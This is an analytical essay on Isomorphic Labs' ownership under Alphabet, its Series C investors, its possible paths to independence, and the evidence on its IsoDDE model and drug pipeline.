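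Voting power doesn't have to match ownership. Alphabet's Class B shares, most of which belong to Google's founders, carry ten votes each. According to share counts in Alphabet's report for the second quarter of 2026, they make up 6.8% of its shares but have about 59% of the votes. Alphabet could keep a similar class for itself at Isomorphic and control the company with a small minority of the shares. Outside investors could also have negotiated vetoes over certain decisions, which would limit Alphabet's freedom on those decisions even if it held most of the votes.

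Dilution alone would take a long time to end Alphabet's majority. If Alphabet now owns 78.5%, each future round sells 10% of the company, and Alphabet buys a fifth of each round, its stake would drop below half in the seventh round. If it stopped buying, that would happen in the fifth. Alphabet would give up control much sooner only if it chose to.

### What loss of control would do to the accounts

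Alphabet consolidates Isomorphic as long as it controls the company. Alphabet's quarterly report refers to two tests of control. Under the voting model, a majority of the votes is usually enough. An owner without a majority can also have control under the variable interest model if it directs the activities that most affect the company's results and stands to gain or lose significantly from them.

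If Alphabet's stake fell to 49%, Isomorphic would not automatically drop out of Alphabet's consolidated accounts. Even a majority owner may have to stop consolidating a company if other shareholders can block ordinary decisions such as the annual budget.

As long as Alphabet controls Isomorphic, it records no accounting profit when outsiders pay a high price for Isomorphic's shares. It added the $558 million it received from such sales in the second quarter directly to shareholders' equity. If Alphabet lost control, it could record a profit, because American accounting rules would require it to revalue its remaining stake.

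If, for example, Alphabet's stake fell to 45% when Isomorphic was worth $50 billion and had net assets of $6 billion on its books, the remaining stake would be worth $22.5 billion and Alphabet's share of the net assets would be $2.7 billion. Alphabet would report the difference, $19.8 billion, as a gain, without necessarily receiving any cash. Investors would notice a gain of that size, about 9% of Alphabet's pre-tax profit for the first half of 2026, but it would hardly transform the company's results.

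Alphabet would also stop including all of Isomorphic's losses in its Other Bets results, and would probably report only its share of them, on a single line. Neither change would affect what the stake is worth, so the accounting gives Alphabet little reason to give up control, although it would indicate that control had ended.

### Hassabis's two employers

Demis Hassabis ran both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he handed day-to-day management of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Hassabis told staff that he would be "leaning into" his role at Isomorphic to speed up its work.

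Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, saw the change as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on science and the future of artificial general intelligence. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, however, Nolan (2026) reported that DeepMind engineers saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Some employees wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave. Google disputed that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

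On either account, Isomorphic should get more of Hassabis's time, which is good for its outside shareholders. Isomorphic quoted Neil Mehta of Greenoaks, who named Hassabis and Max Jaderberg when explaining why he was investing. Those shareholders must have worried that the chief executive was also running one of the world's largest AI laboratories.

Hassabis still has obligations to both Alphabet and Isomorphic, whose interests can differ. A discovery at DeepMind might be useful both to Isomorphic and to Google Cloud, which sells AI tools to drug companies. Alphabet keeps all the profit if Google Cloud sells it, but shares the profit with outsiders if Isomorphic does. As Alphabet's chief scientist, Hassabis might have to advise on that choice. Companies usually guard against such conflicts by having directors with no stake in the other company approve these arrangements. Isomorphic hasn't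 said whether it does this.

Hassabis's position also gives him some power over Alphabet. As majority owner, Alphabet can replace him as chief executive, but doing so could cost it billions because much of Isomorphic's $50 billion valuation depends on investors' confidence in him. If Isomorphic became fully independent, he would probably have to give up his senior posts at Alphabet or take a smaller role at one of the two companies.

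### AlphaFold, DeepMind and computing

Bloomberg described commercialising AlphaFold as the reason for forming Isomorphic, but neither Isomorphic nor Alphabet has published the licence to use it. Alphabet couldn't take away AlphaFold 2, because anyone can use it commercially. The licence matters more for AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released to outside scientists only for non-commercial research. Isomorphic helped to develop AlphaFold 3, but how it and DeepMind own and share the rights isn't public.

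IsoDDE has presumably reduced this dependence, since it is proprietary. Isomorphic has also filed patents in its own name. The patent database IPqwery lists 21 records for the company, including 12 in the class for predicting how molecules dock and bind, though some records may cover the same invention in different countries. Patents are a poor guide to how dependent Isomorphic remains, because its trained models and the data behind them may be worth more, and companies usually keep those secret.

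Anyone buying shares would want to know whether Isomorphic can keep using DeepMind's future research if Alphabet gives up control. That access is probably worth a little less now. Nolan reports that three AlphaFold veterans, John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, left DeepMind for Anthropic in 2026. Some of the knowledge behind AlphaFold is therefore now at a competitor, though DeepMind still employs many people who could help with biology.

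Computing is a more immediate need. Dina notes that Hassabis made his remark about "very secure compute pipelines" while turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia was worrying other AI companies. He didn't name the supplier in the reported remark, but Alphabet is the obvious candidate. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

Alphabet can supply computing to a company it doesn't control. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left in August to co-found Discovery Loop, an independent company that wants to automate research. Alphabet is a founding investor and will provide the cloud computing. An independent Isomorphic could sign a similar contract, but it might lose priority when chips are scarce, since a parent has a stronger reason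 to look after a subsidiary than a customer.

The price Alphabet charges Isomorphic for computing also affects the other shareholders. If Alphabet owns 80% of Isomorphic and overcharges it by $100 million, Alphabet gains $100 million as the supplier and loses $80 million as an owner, and the other shareholders lose the remaining $20 million. If it undercharges, it subsidises them in the same proportion. Large minority investors often insist on approving such contracts, and I expect the November investors asked about them, but no terms are public.

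### Why Alphabet wants outside investors

Alphabet could easily have paid for the whole Series C. The round equals about 6% of its capital spending in the first half of 2026, when it also spent $22 billion on private companies' shares and similar investments.

Alphabet's reasons for bringing in outsiders probably have more to do with Isomorphic than with its own finances. In those six months, Alphabet raised about $50 billion from new shares and $56 billion from debt. Its operations brought in $84.9 billion, only slightly more than it spent on property and equipment, and it spent another $33.7 billion on acquisitions. Saving $3 billion or $4 billion on Isomorphic would barely reduce its need for cash, and it means giving up part of any future profit.

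The most convincing explanation is shares for staff. Nolan reports that DeepMind employees were leaving partly to join AI companies before they went public, hoping to get rich from the shares. Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, but employees said these weren't enough.

If Isomorphic does well, its own shares can reward employees far more than Alphabet's can. If Alphabet were worth $4 trillion and owned 80% of Isomorphic, a rise in Isomorphic's value from $50 billion to $150 billion would add only about 2% to Alphabet's value. An employee with $1 million in Isomorphic shares would gain $2 million, while one with $1 million in Alphabet shares would gain about $20,000. The evidence is indirect, because Nolan's sources worked at DeepMind and Isomorphic hasn't published its share scheme, but the two companies recruit similar researchers.

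Alphabet may also want **a market price** for Isomorphic. This motive overlaps with the last one, since staff shares need a believable value. A price negotiated with outsiders also helps when Isomorphic raises more money or buys another company with its shares. Outside investors led all three of its announced rounds, which fits this motive. The secrecy about the valuation fits less well. If Alphabet mainly wanted to show the public what Isomorphic was worth, it could have let the company announce the price, as Waymo did in February. But the employees and potential investors who most need the price can learn it privately.

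Under Ruth Porat, Alphabet has been encouraging its Other Bets to operate more like independent start-ups, according to Storyboard18's *Alphabet moves to spin off life sciences unit Verily amid antitrust case*. Money was a reason for this even before the AI boom. The Other Bets had an operating loss of about $5.3 billion in 2021, and Fortune reported in 2022 that Alphabet was pushing them towards profitability.

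Outside investors can help by asking awkward questions before they buy, but it's doubtful how much discipline they provide afterwards. Investors offered Isomorphic more money than it wanted, so those who got in are in a weak position to demand cuts. They also have few votes, and if they refuse to put in more money, Alphabet can do so itself.

Outsiders bear part of the loss if Isomorphic's drugs fail. This matters little to Alphabet now because it has large cash reserves. It will matter more if Isomorphic takes many drugs through large trials by itself, which could cost tens of billions of dollars. It is plausible that Alphabet wants investors who already know the company by then, but there is no direct evidence for this.

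Selling shares to outsiders may be preparation for separating Isomorphic from Alphabet. Venture funds eventually have to return money to their limited partners, so having them as shareholders creates pressure for a listing or a sale. Hassabis said in May 2026 that a full spin-off from Alphabet was "definitely" possible. That is better evidence than anything in the funding announcements, but it doesn't show that a spin-off is planned. Alphabet has sold shares in other businesses for years without separating from them.

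I think Alphabet let outsiders invest mainly to offer shares to staff and establish a credible price for Isomorphic, and secondarily to keep open the option of separating the company. The evidence for each reason would be stronger if Isomorphic published its share scheme or its agreement with investors. For now, Alphabet's handling of Waymo and Verily, two Other Bets that took outside money earlier, is more informative.

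### Waymo: six years of outside money under Alphabet's control

Waymo, the self-driving car company, first sold shares to outsiders in 2020. It has since become far more valuable, and Alphabet is still its majority investor.

| Round | Size | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, in two stages | About $3 billion | Silver Lake, Canada's public pension fund, Mubadala | About $30 billion in press reports |
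| June 2021 | $2.5 billion | None named | Not disclosed |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Alphabet | More than $45 billion in press reports |
| February 2026 | $16 billion | Dragoneer, DST Global, Sequoia Capital | $126 billion post-money |

The figures for the latest round come from Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). It names three outside leads, but they supplied a small part of the money. Alphabet was to contribute $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), which leaves $3 billion for everyone else. (Alphabet's accounts show $3.2 billion from outsiders that quarter, so this report also lends some support to the accounting estimates for Isomorphic.)

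Alphabet supplied about 81% of Waymo's $16 billion round. If it owned 80% of Waymo beforehand, its stake rose slightly, to 80.2%. The round may therefore have left Alphabet with as much control as before, even though three outside investors led it.

Greenoaks and Sequoia led Isomorphic's Series C and negotiated the price, but Alphabet may have bought more shares than both of them together. In its announcement, Waymo called Alphabet its "majority investor", while Isomorphic mentioned only "continued significant investment", which describes the money Alphabet put in rather than the size of its stake.

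Several of Isomorphic's backers had already invested in Waymo under this arrangement. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo Confirms $16 Billion Round At $126 Billion Valuation* lists Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Temasek, GV and CapitalG among the investors. Andreessen Horowitz was already a shareholder, as WardsAuto notes, and had been one since 2020. Mubadala, a founding partner of Isomorphic's backer MGX, also invested, through Mubadala Capital. Greenoaks, Thrive, MGX and the UK fund are not on the list.

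Sequoia co-led Waymo's round nine months before it co-led Isomorphic's. Waymo's investors from 2020 have waited more than six years without a listing, although their shares are worth much more on paper. Sequoia must have known that it, too, could be a minority shareholder in an Alphabet company for a long time. Its decision to invest in Isomorphic anyway suggests that Alphabet treats its minority investors tolerably well, or at least that Sequoia expects it to. It also weakens the idea that professional investors wouldn't buy Isomorphic shares without a promise of early separation.

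Waymo needs huge amounts of cash because it has to buy cars and open depots in one city after another. Isomorphic may later need as much for trials, but it can also license a drug to a partner that pays for them. If it does so often, it will need Alphabet's money less than Waymo does.

### Verily: how Alphabet gave up control

By contrast, Verily, Alphabet's health data company, announced a $300 million round on 19 March 2026 that would leave Alphabet as a "significant minority investor" without a controlling stake. University of Colorado Anschutz's *Verily Secures $300 Million Investment to Advance its Precision Health AI Strategy* (2026) lists Series X Capital as the lead investor, alongside Alphabet, the hospital group UCHealth, the university and others.

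Outsiders had owned part of Verily for nine years by then. Temasek invested $800 million in 2017, and Silver Lake led a $1 billion round in 2019. Alphabet led another $1 billion round in September 2022. The analyst Daniel Ives told Fortune at the time that the cash would let Verily make more acquisitions. Fortune also compared the changes at Verily with an earlier restructuring at Waymo, so the two companies seemed to be on similar paths.

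Verily finished separating its technology and operations from Google's by the end of 2024, according to Storyboard18, which included moving from Google's internal systems to Google Cloud, the service that any customer can buy. In August 2025 it closed its medical device programme and cut staff to put more money into AI (Becker's Hospital Review, *Alphabet’s Verily shutters medical device unit*). The round that ended Alphabet's control came seven months later. Verily also changed from a limited liability company into a corporation (Fierce Biotech, *Verily banks $300M to accelerate AI road map, transitions to independent company*) and became Verily Health.

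Ordinary dilution alone probably did not end Alphabet's control of Verily. An owner with 60% that buys nothing in a $300 million round loses its majority only if the new shares make up more than a sixth of the company, which means a post-money valuation below $1.8 billion. Alphabet bought some shares, so the valuation would have had to be lower still. Either Verily's value had collapsed since the $1 billion round, or Alphabet agreed to give up shares or votes when the company changed its legal form. In both cases, Alphabet could easily have kept control by investing more but decided not to.

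The new lead investor, Series X Capital, had some connection to Alphabet. Pennic (2026), in *Why Verily Raised $300M to Become an Independent Precision AI Health Giant*, describes it as a fund set up to turn projects from Google X, the laboratory where Verily began, into independent companies. A buyer with that purpose makes a separation easier, but the price it pays is weaker evidence of the company's value than a price paid by an investor with no such connection.

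In *Our Next Chapter*, Gillett (2026) presented independence as Verily's next phase of growth, though as its chief executive he had reason to describe it favourably. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested a commercial reason for independence: hospitals and other health organisations may trust Verily more readily with sensitive data if Google's parent doesn't control it.

There is little sign so far that drug companies feel the same about Isomorphic, though they might, since they share valuable research with it. All four of its pharmaceutical partners signed while Alphabet was in control, and Merck even supplies data for IsoDDE. Other companies may have refused to sign because of Alphabet's control without saying so publicly, but neutrality isn't an urgent problem for a business with partners of that size.

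The more general lesson from Verily is that Alphabet gives up control of a business when it no longer thinks control is worth the money. On present evidence, Isomorphic looks more like Waymo. In May, Porat credited it with "extraordinary progress", a very different tone from her praise for Verily's "tenacity" as that company left. Isomorphic is also closer to what Alphabet now cares about most, and because investors are eager to buy its shares, Alphabet has little reason to sell it cheaply.

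Temasek has invested in all three companies, so it has experienced both outcomes. It bought Isomorphic shares for a second time eight months after Alphabet gave up control of Verily.

### How Isomorphic could leave Alphabet

It's unclear what kind of separation Hassabis meant by "definitely", because people use "spin-off" loosely. In finance it usually means that a parent company gives its shares in a subsidiary to its own shareholders. In the technology industry it can mean almost any new company that comes out of an existing one, and in that sense Isomorphic has been a spin-off since 2021.

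These are the main possibilities, with the evidence that would point to each.

| Route | What happens to Alphabet's stake | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet keeps its majority | It falls slowly, or not at all | Alphabet buys a large part of each new round and goes on consolidating Isomorphic |
| Alphabet becomes a minority holder | It falls below half, and Alphabet gives up other means of control | A change in the UK register of controllers, a revaluation gain in Alphabet's accounts, or the words "minority investor" |
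| Isomorphic lists on a stock exchange | It falls a little at first, then further if Alphabet sells | A prospectus, new independent directors and published contracts with Google |
| Alphabet distributes its shares to its own shareholders | It falls to little or nothing | An announcement by Alphabet's board, followed by a registration document for the new company |

A listing wouldn't necessarily end Alphabet's control. SoftBank sold only about a tenth of the chip designer Arm when Arm listed in 2023. Alphabet could likewise sell a small stake in Isomorphic and still choose the company's board. The venture investors could then sell their shares on the market, usually after a waiting period of several months, and staff could sell theirs too.

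A stock market listing would also give outsiders the most information, because a company that lists in the United States has to publish its main shareholders, the terms of its shares and its important contracts with related companies. Those contracts would probably include the AlphaFold licence and the computing arrangements.

Distributing Isomorphic's shares to Alphabet's shareholders would separate the two companies most completely, but it would raise no cash for either, and selling shares to outsiders makes it harder. For the distribution to be free of American tax, Alphabet would generally have to control at least 80% of Isomorphic's votes just beforehand. With the 78.5% stake assumed earlier and one vote per share, it would already fall short. Companies can sometimes solve this by creating shares with extra votes, but a parent planning to distribute a subsidiary soon would be careful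 about selling too much of it first. A distribution therefore looks less likely than a listing.

Outsiders might be able to see Isomorphic preparing to take the Verily route. It would need its own computing contracts and settled rights to any DeepMind technology it still uses, and Hassabis would have to decide which company he worked for. Isomorphic has announced none of these changes, and its chief executive took on a new job at Alphabet only three months before the Series C. For the next year or two, Alphabet will most likely keep its majority while Isomorphic tries to get its first drugs into trials. Good results would make a listing much easier to sell to the public.

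## What the investor list shows about the drugs and the price

The investor list is decent evidence that people who could see Isomorphic Labs' private data found no obvious reason not to invest. It is much weaker evidence that the drugs will work or that the company is worth about $50 billion. Most of the named investors know more about AI than about medicine, and about half also own shares in other companies that design drugs with AI. The published tests of IsoDDE, the terms that drug companies agreed to, and the results of other AI-designed drugs in trials are better evidence about the science.

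### Why the list counts for something

A firm that leads a $5 billion round can ask to see almost anything, so Greenoaks and Sequoia could have read the confidential animal data, examined the molecules and called the partners' scientists. They probably also knew about the Merck deal, which Isomorphic announced two days after the round. Outsiders have much less information, so it is reasonable to give some weight to the judgement of people who saw more.

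Investors also competed more over the price in November than in May. Hassabis went back to Thrive in May because he "didn't want to spend months road-showing", he told Bloomberg, according to Quartz. Six months later, two firms with no earlier stake negotiated the price, investors offered more money than the company accepted, and all seven earlier backers bought again. Each of these facts is weak evidence on its own, but a company with alarming data would have struggled to achieve all three.

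Private data has limits, though. Laboratory and animal tests are fairly good at showing whether a molecule reaches its target, how long it stays in the body and whether it is poisonous at useful doses. They are much worse at showing whether acting on that target helps a patient. The new investors may also have had little time to study the data. Bloomberg first reported early talks only 40 days before the announcement, although some investors may have started earlier.

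### Few of the backers are drug specialists

Of the ten named backers, GV, Andreessen Horowitz and Temasek have substantial life-science teams. GV invests Alphabet's money, and Andreessen Horowitz hasn't said whether its biology fund or its growth fund made the investment. Sequoia and Thrive have invested in health companies but are mainly technology investors. Greenoaks, MGX, CapitalG and the UK fund have even less connection to drug development.

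The firms that usually fund new biotech companies, such as ARCH Venture Partners, OrbiMed and RA Capital, are not among the named investors. ARCH and another specialist, Foresite, created Xaira, an expensive AI drug company, so specialists don't avoid such companies on principle. Some of them may be among the unnamed investors, or they may have found $50 billion too much for a company with no drug in trials.

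Theranos, a blood-testing company, is an extreme example of why this matters. It raised more than $700 million, much of it from wealthy families with little experience of medical technology, before its tests turned out not to work. GV had looked at Theranos and declined to invest. Nothing suggests that Isomorphic has misled anyone, but backing from well-known investors is weak evidence for a company's technology if they can't judge the science.

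Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told BioSpace in May that investors had spent two years pushing AI drug developers away from "platform promises" and towards specific clinical results. He thought Isomorphic had escaped that pressure because of Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo". He called it "probably a healthy split" for technology investors to fund rounds like Isomorphic's while the rest of the industry concentrates on getting drugs to patients.

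If he is right, the investor list adds little evidence about the drugs, because investors who came for Hassabis's Nobel Prize and Alphabet's support were acting on public information. The trade press also tends to treat the Series C as news about AI investment. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* introduces it as another sign of investors' "insatiable appetite for AI companies".

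### A bet on medicines or on AI?

Seven of the ten named backers have invested in at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and five have invested in another company that uses AI to find drugs. The table gives the year of one announced or reported investment, which is not always the first. A dash means no stake is widely known. Some investors may have sold their shares since.

| Backer | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Other AI drug companies |
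|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenoaks | – | 2026 | – | – |
| Sequoia Capital | 2021 | 2026 | 2024 | Xaira, 2024 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2023 | – | 2024 | insitro, 2018; Genesis Therapeutics, 2019 |
| Thrive Capital | 2023 | – | – | Chai Discovery, 2024 |
| MGX | 2024 | 2026 | 2024 | – |
| Temasek | – | 2026 | – | Insilico Medicine, 2025 |
| Alphabet | – | 2023 | Through SpaceX | – |
| GV | – | – | – | insitro, 2018 |
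| CapitalG | – | – | – | – |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | – | – | – | – |

(SpaceX, in which Alphabet has owned shares since 2015, took over xAI in February 2026.)

Greenoaks and MGX seem to be betting mostly on AI. Neither is known for backing drug companies, and both have invested in large AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz, GV and Temasek have invested for years in biotech companies, both those that use AI and those that don't, so they could easily have invested because of the drugs. Sequoia and Thrive are somewhere in between.

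If enthusiasm for AI collapses, Isomorphic's valuation will probably fall along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, even if its molecules are as good as before. An investor who already owns a lot of AI shares therefore diversifies less by investing in Isomorphic than in an ordinary drug company.

In another way, though, Isomorphic works as a hedge. General AI models might become so good at biology that a specialist drug designer loses its advantage, and the developers of those models would then gain much of the value. An investor with shares in both Anthropic and Isomorphic can do well either way, and so needs less confidence in Isomorphic to buy its shares. Sequoia's investment is therefore a little less informative than the same investment by a fund with no AI developers in its portfolio.

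This kind of competition has already begun. OpenAI released a life-science model this year, and Chai Discovery, which OpenAI backs, raised $400 million in July, according to Dina. Huxiu's *诺奖得主，融了330亿* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving into AI drug discovery, and that DeepMind's original AlphaFold team broke up in July and some of its members joined Isomorphic. Three other AlphaFold veterans went to Anthropic, in which Alphabet owns shares (14% in early 2025, according to court filings).

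Thrive has the most direct conflict, because it has backed Isomorphic, OpenAI and Chai. If it gets confidential reports from all three, it could learn which targets Isomorphic is pursuing while advising a competitor. Venture firms usually handle this by assigning different partners to each company and keeping their information separate. American competition law also limits when one person can sit on the boards of competing companies, and regulators think the same limits apply to a firm. Isomorphic hasn't disclosed which investors have board seats or access to its research.

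Investors worry less about such conflicts than they used to. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it reportedly asked its investors not to fund close rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. MGX took part in that round and has since invested in both.

### What famous investors predict

Companies with well-known venture investors do better on average, but this could be because the investors choose better companies or because they help the companies after investing. Isomorphic's investor list would be informative only if the investors are good at choosing, since Alphabet can already provide most of the help a venture firm offers. Economists have found ways to separate the two explanations, but they have mostly studied much younger companies raising far less money.

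Companies backed by experienced venture investors go public more often. Morten Sørensen (2007), in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, estimated from some 1,700 American venture investments that the investors' choice of companies explains almost twice as much of this as the help they give. Which company an investor ends up with depends partly on who else is looking for a deal nearby at the time, which has nothing to do with how helpful the investor is, and Sørensen used this to separate the two effects. Help still matters, since Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, found that start-ups became more innovative and more likely to go public or be sold after a new airline route made it easier for their investors to visit.

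But choosing well doesn't always require skill. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020) that each additional stock market listing among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate up to 8% higher for its later ones. The successful firms showed no lasting ability to pick the right places and times to invest, but their early success led them into later rounds and larger syndicates, which suggests that a good reputation brings better opportunities. The Series C was a later round with a large syndicate, and investors didn't need unusual insight to notice Isomorphic.

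*Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999), a study of 301 biotech companies, is closer to this case. It found that companies with prominent partners and investors went public sooner and at higher valuations, and that much of the benefit came from the status of those partners and investors. That is encouraging for Isomorphic's shareholders, but the study didn't measure drug approvals, and prestigious investors can raise a company's valuation without improving its drugs.

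Start-ups may also accept a lower price for their shares from a prestigious investor. David Hsu's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004) examined 148 offers to 51 start-ups. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputed investor, and those investors paid 10% to 14% less for their shares. If Greenoaks and Sequoia got the same discount, a less famous investor would have had to value Isomorphic at around $56 billion to $58 billion. But Isomorphic has little need to pay for more prestige, because Alphabet is its parent and a Nobel laureate runs it.

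Research on who leads a round is more favourable to Isomorphic. *Insider Financing and Venture Capital Returns* (Ewens, Rhodes-Kropf and Strebulaev, 2016) found that companies were more likely to fail, and less likely to go public, after rounds funded only by existing investors. *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?* (Broughman and Fried, 2012), which studied a small group of Silicon Valley start-ups, found that existing investors mostly funded such rounds when the company couldn't attract new money, and that they paid relatively high prices. Isomorphic's November round had new investors and new leads, so neither finding applies to it. This doesn't set the round apart from the company's others, however, because each of its announced rounds brought in at least one new investor.

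The price set in a very large round can overstate what a company is worth. *Money Chasing Deals?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) examined more than 4,000 venture investments and found that a doubling of the money flowing into venture funds raised valuations by 7% to 21%, with no apparent link to how well the companies eventually did. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) valued the different share classes of 135 American start-ups with headline valuations of at least $1 billion and found that the headline figures were 48% too high on average. At that average, a headline valuation of $50 billion would correspond to about $34 billion, but the correction varies a lot from company to company.

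Plenty of cash can even lead to worse decisions about drugs. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Companies that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from Phase 1 to Phase 2, but their Phase 2 results were much worse. The pattern was strongest among inexperienced companies with a lot of cash. Isomorphic, with $7.7 billion raised and no drug yet in trials, will soon fit that description. But with twenty-odd programmes, it may find it easier to abandon a weak drug than companies that depended on one or two did.

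### What outsiders could check about IsoDDE

Isomorphic's scientific case rests mainly on a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called the results a major advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" but added that "we know nothing of the details". His praise is better evidence than an investor's because he would be a competitor if IsoDDE were open.

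IsoDDE's performance on molecules very unlike those in the training data impressed him most. It got about half of the hardest cases right on Runs N' Poses, the relevant public test. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested several other models on a similar set of 90 small molecules. AlphaFold 3's most confident prediction was right in 29% of those cases, close to the quarter that Isomorphic had reported for it. With 90 cases, chance could easily move a score of 50% by ten points either way, but it is unlikely to explain a jump from a quarter to a half.

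The report's results for antibodies, the large proteins behind many modern medicines, are also strong. On 334 unfamiliar pairs of antibodies and targets, IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and almost 20 times as many as Boltz-2, an open model from MIT, according to Isomorphic Labs. On another test, FoldBench, Buntz puts IsoDDE at about 76% and AlphaFold 3 at 48%, a ratio of only 1.6. The size of the lead evidently depends a lot on the test and on what counts as a correct answer.

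A bigger uncertainty is the training data, because Isomorphic gave its cutoff date but did not publish its contents. *STORM* (2026), a paper about predicting binding strength, argues that this makes IsoDDE's scores impossible to compare with other models', because a difference might come from the data alone. Diego del Alamo, a scientist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private protein structures before it published the report. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz-2, thinks private data probably wasn't essential, since his own team is still making large gains with public data.

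Investors should care which of them is right. If Corso is right, competitors can catch up without signing deals with drug companies, and IsoDDE's lead may not last. If the lead comes from private data, it could last longer, but Isomorphic would depend on partners who might not want to share their data.

The first serious attempt to catch up came five months later, in July, with an open model called OpenDDE. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that OpenDDE reaches IsoDDE's published accuracy on several structure tests, though its developers don't claim to have optimised it for placing small molecules or ranking how tightly they bind. On the 90 hard cases, OpenDDE's top prediction was right only 16% of the time, well below AlphaFold 3. Open models have caught up on some measures, but apparently not yet on the one that impressed AlQuraishi.

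The Series C investors may have seen better results than these. Max Jaderberg told *Nature* that the company has other versions of IsoDDE, including some for its partners that use different data.

### The first trial keeps moving

Isomorphic's expected date for its first human trial has moved twice:

| When | Expected first trial | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2026 | End of 2025 | Not given |
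| January 2026 | End of 2026 | Not given |
| May 2026 | End of 2026 | 17 |
| November 2026 | No date, with more to announce in 2027 | More than 20 |

A delay of a year or so is common in drug development and isn't worrying by itself. But the company's confidence has hardly changed as the dates have slipped. Fortune's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions* (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company was gearing up for its first human trials. In November 2026, Jaderberg said its preclinical data was "helping us to gear up for clinical developments". According to Dina, he also said that "our hypothesis has been proven". His private data may support that claim if the hypothesis is that AI can design good molecules faster, but nobody can know yet whether those molecules make better medicines.

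The growth from 17 programmes to more than 20 in six months shows that Isomorphic can start projects quickly, but not how far any of them has got. Hassabis said that regulatory submissions were on track. In the United States, a company can normally begin a trial 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, so this claim should be fairly easy to check in 2027. According to *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026), an article on a hedge fund news site, the company has said that filings for its first cancer programme are progressing.

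### Drug companies as better witnesses

The partners' decisions are stronger evidence about the science than the investors' are, because the partners make medicines and can test the molecules themselves. The best example is Novartis, which worked with Isomorphic for a year and then added up to three more programmes. Its scientists would have known by then whether the designs were any good, and as far as anyone knows, Novartis had no Isomorphic shares to protect.

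Novartis and Lilly were cautious about how much they committed at the start, however. BioSpace reports that Lilly paid $45 million upfront and promised up to $1.7 billion in later payments, while Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and promised up to $1.2 billion more. The upfront money was less than 3% of the maximum for Lilly and about 3% for Novartis.

Lilly has since paid a competitor, Insilico Medicine, $115 million upfront in a deal worth up to about $2.75 billion, according to 虎嗅网. The upfront payment is over 4% of the total and more than twice what Isomorphic received from Lilly. The deal shows that Lilly is backing more than one company, as many of Isomorphic's investors are. It doesn't prove that Lilly prefers Insilico's technology, because it may have covered molecules that were further along in development.

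Johnson & Johnson's agreement covers several targets and several kinds of medicine, so it will test more of IsoDDE than a deal limited to small molecules would. Merck's agreement covers a single target, but Merck will take any resulting drug through preclinical work and trials, which could cost far more than the upfront payment. Merck's George Addona told Morningstar that the aim was to find better candidates faster. That goal is more modest than solving all disease, and the published evidence supports it reasonably well.

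### How other AI-designed drugs have done

Other companies' trials are the closest available evidence on whether AI-designed molecules become useful drugs. By the end of 2023, 24 such molecules had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and 21 had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. That is an 88% success rate, compared with a historical industry rate of 40% to 65%. With so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

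The advantage disappeared in Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works: about 40% succeeded, roughly the usual rate, though the sample was even smaller. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation, which is that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties, but whether a drug works depends largely on choosing the right biological target. Even the Phase 1 advantage may be partly due to factors other than AI. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* argue that most AI programmes have used familiar targets and chemistry, which were already less likely to cause safety problems.

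Better molecules alone would help Isomorphic, but not enormously. If 60% of drugs pass Phase 3 and the historical Phase 1 rate is 52.5%, the middle of the range, an ordinary drug has about a 13% chance of passing all three phases, while one with the AI drugs' Phase 1 record has a 21% chance. Out of twenty drugs, about four would succeed instead of two or three. The odds are usually worse in cancer, one of Isomorphic's two main areas. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the chance of a cancer drug passing all three phases below 5%.

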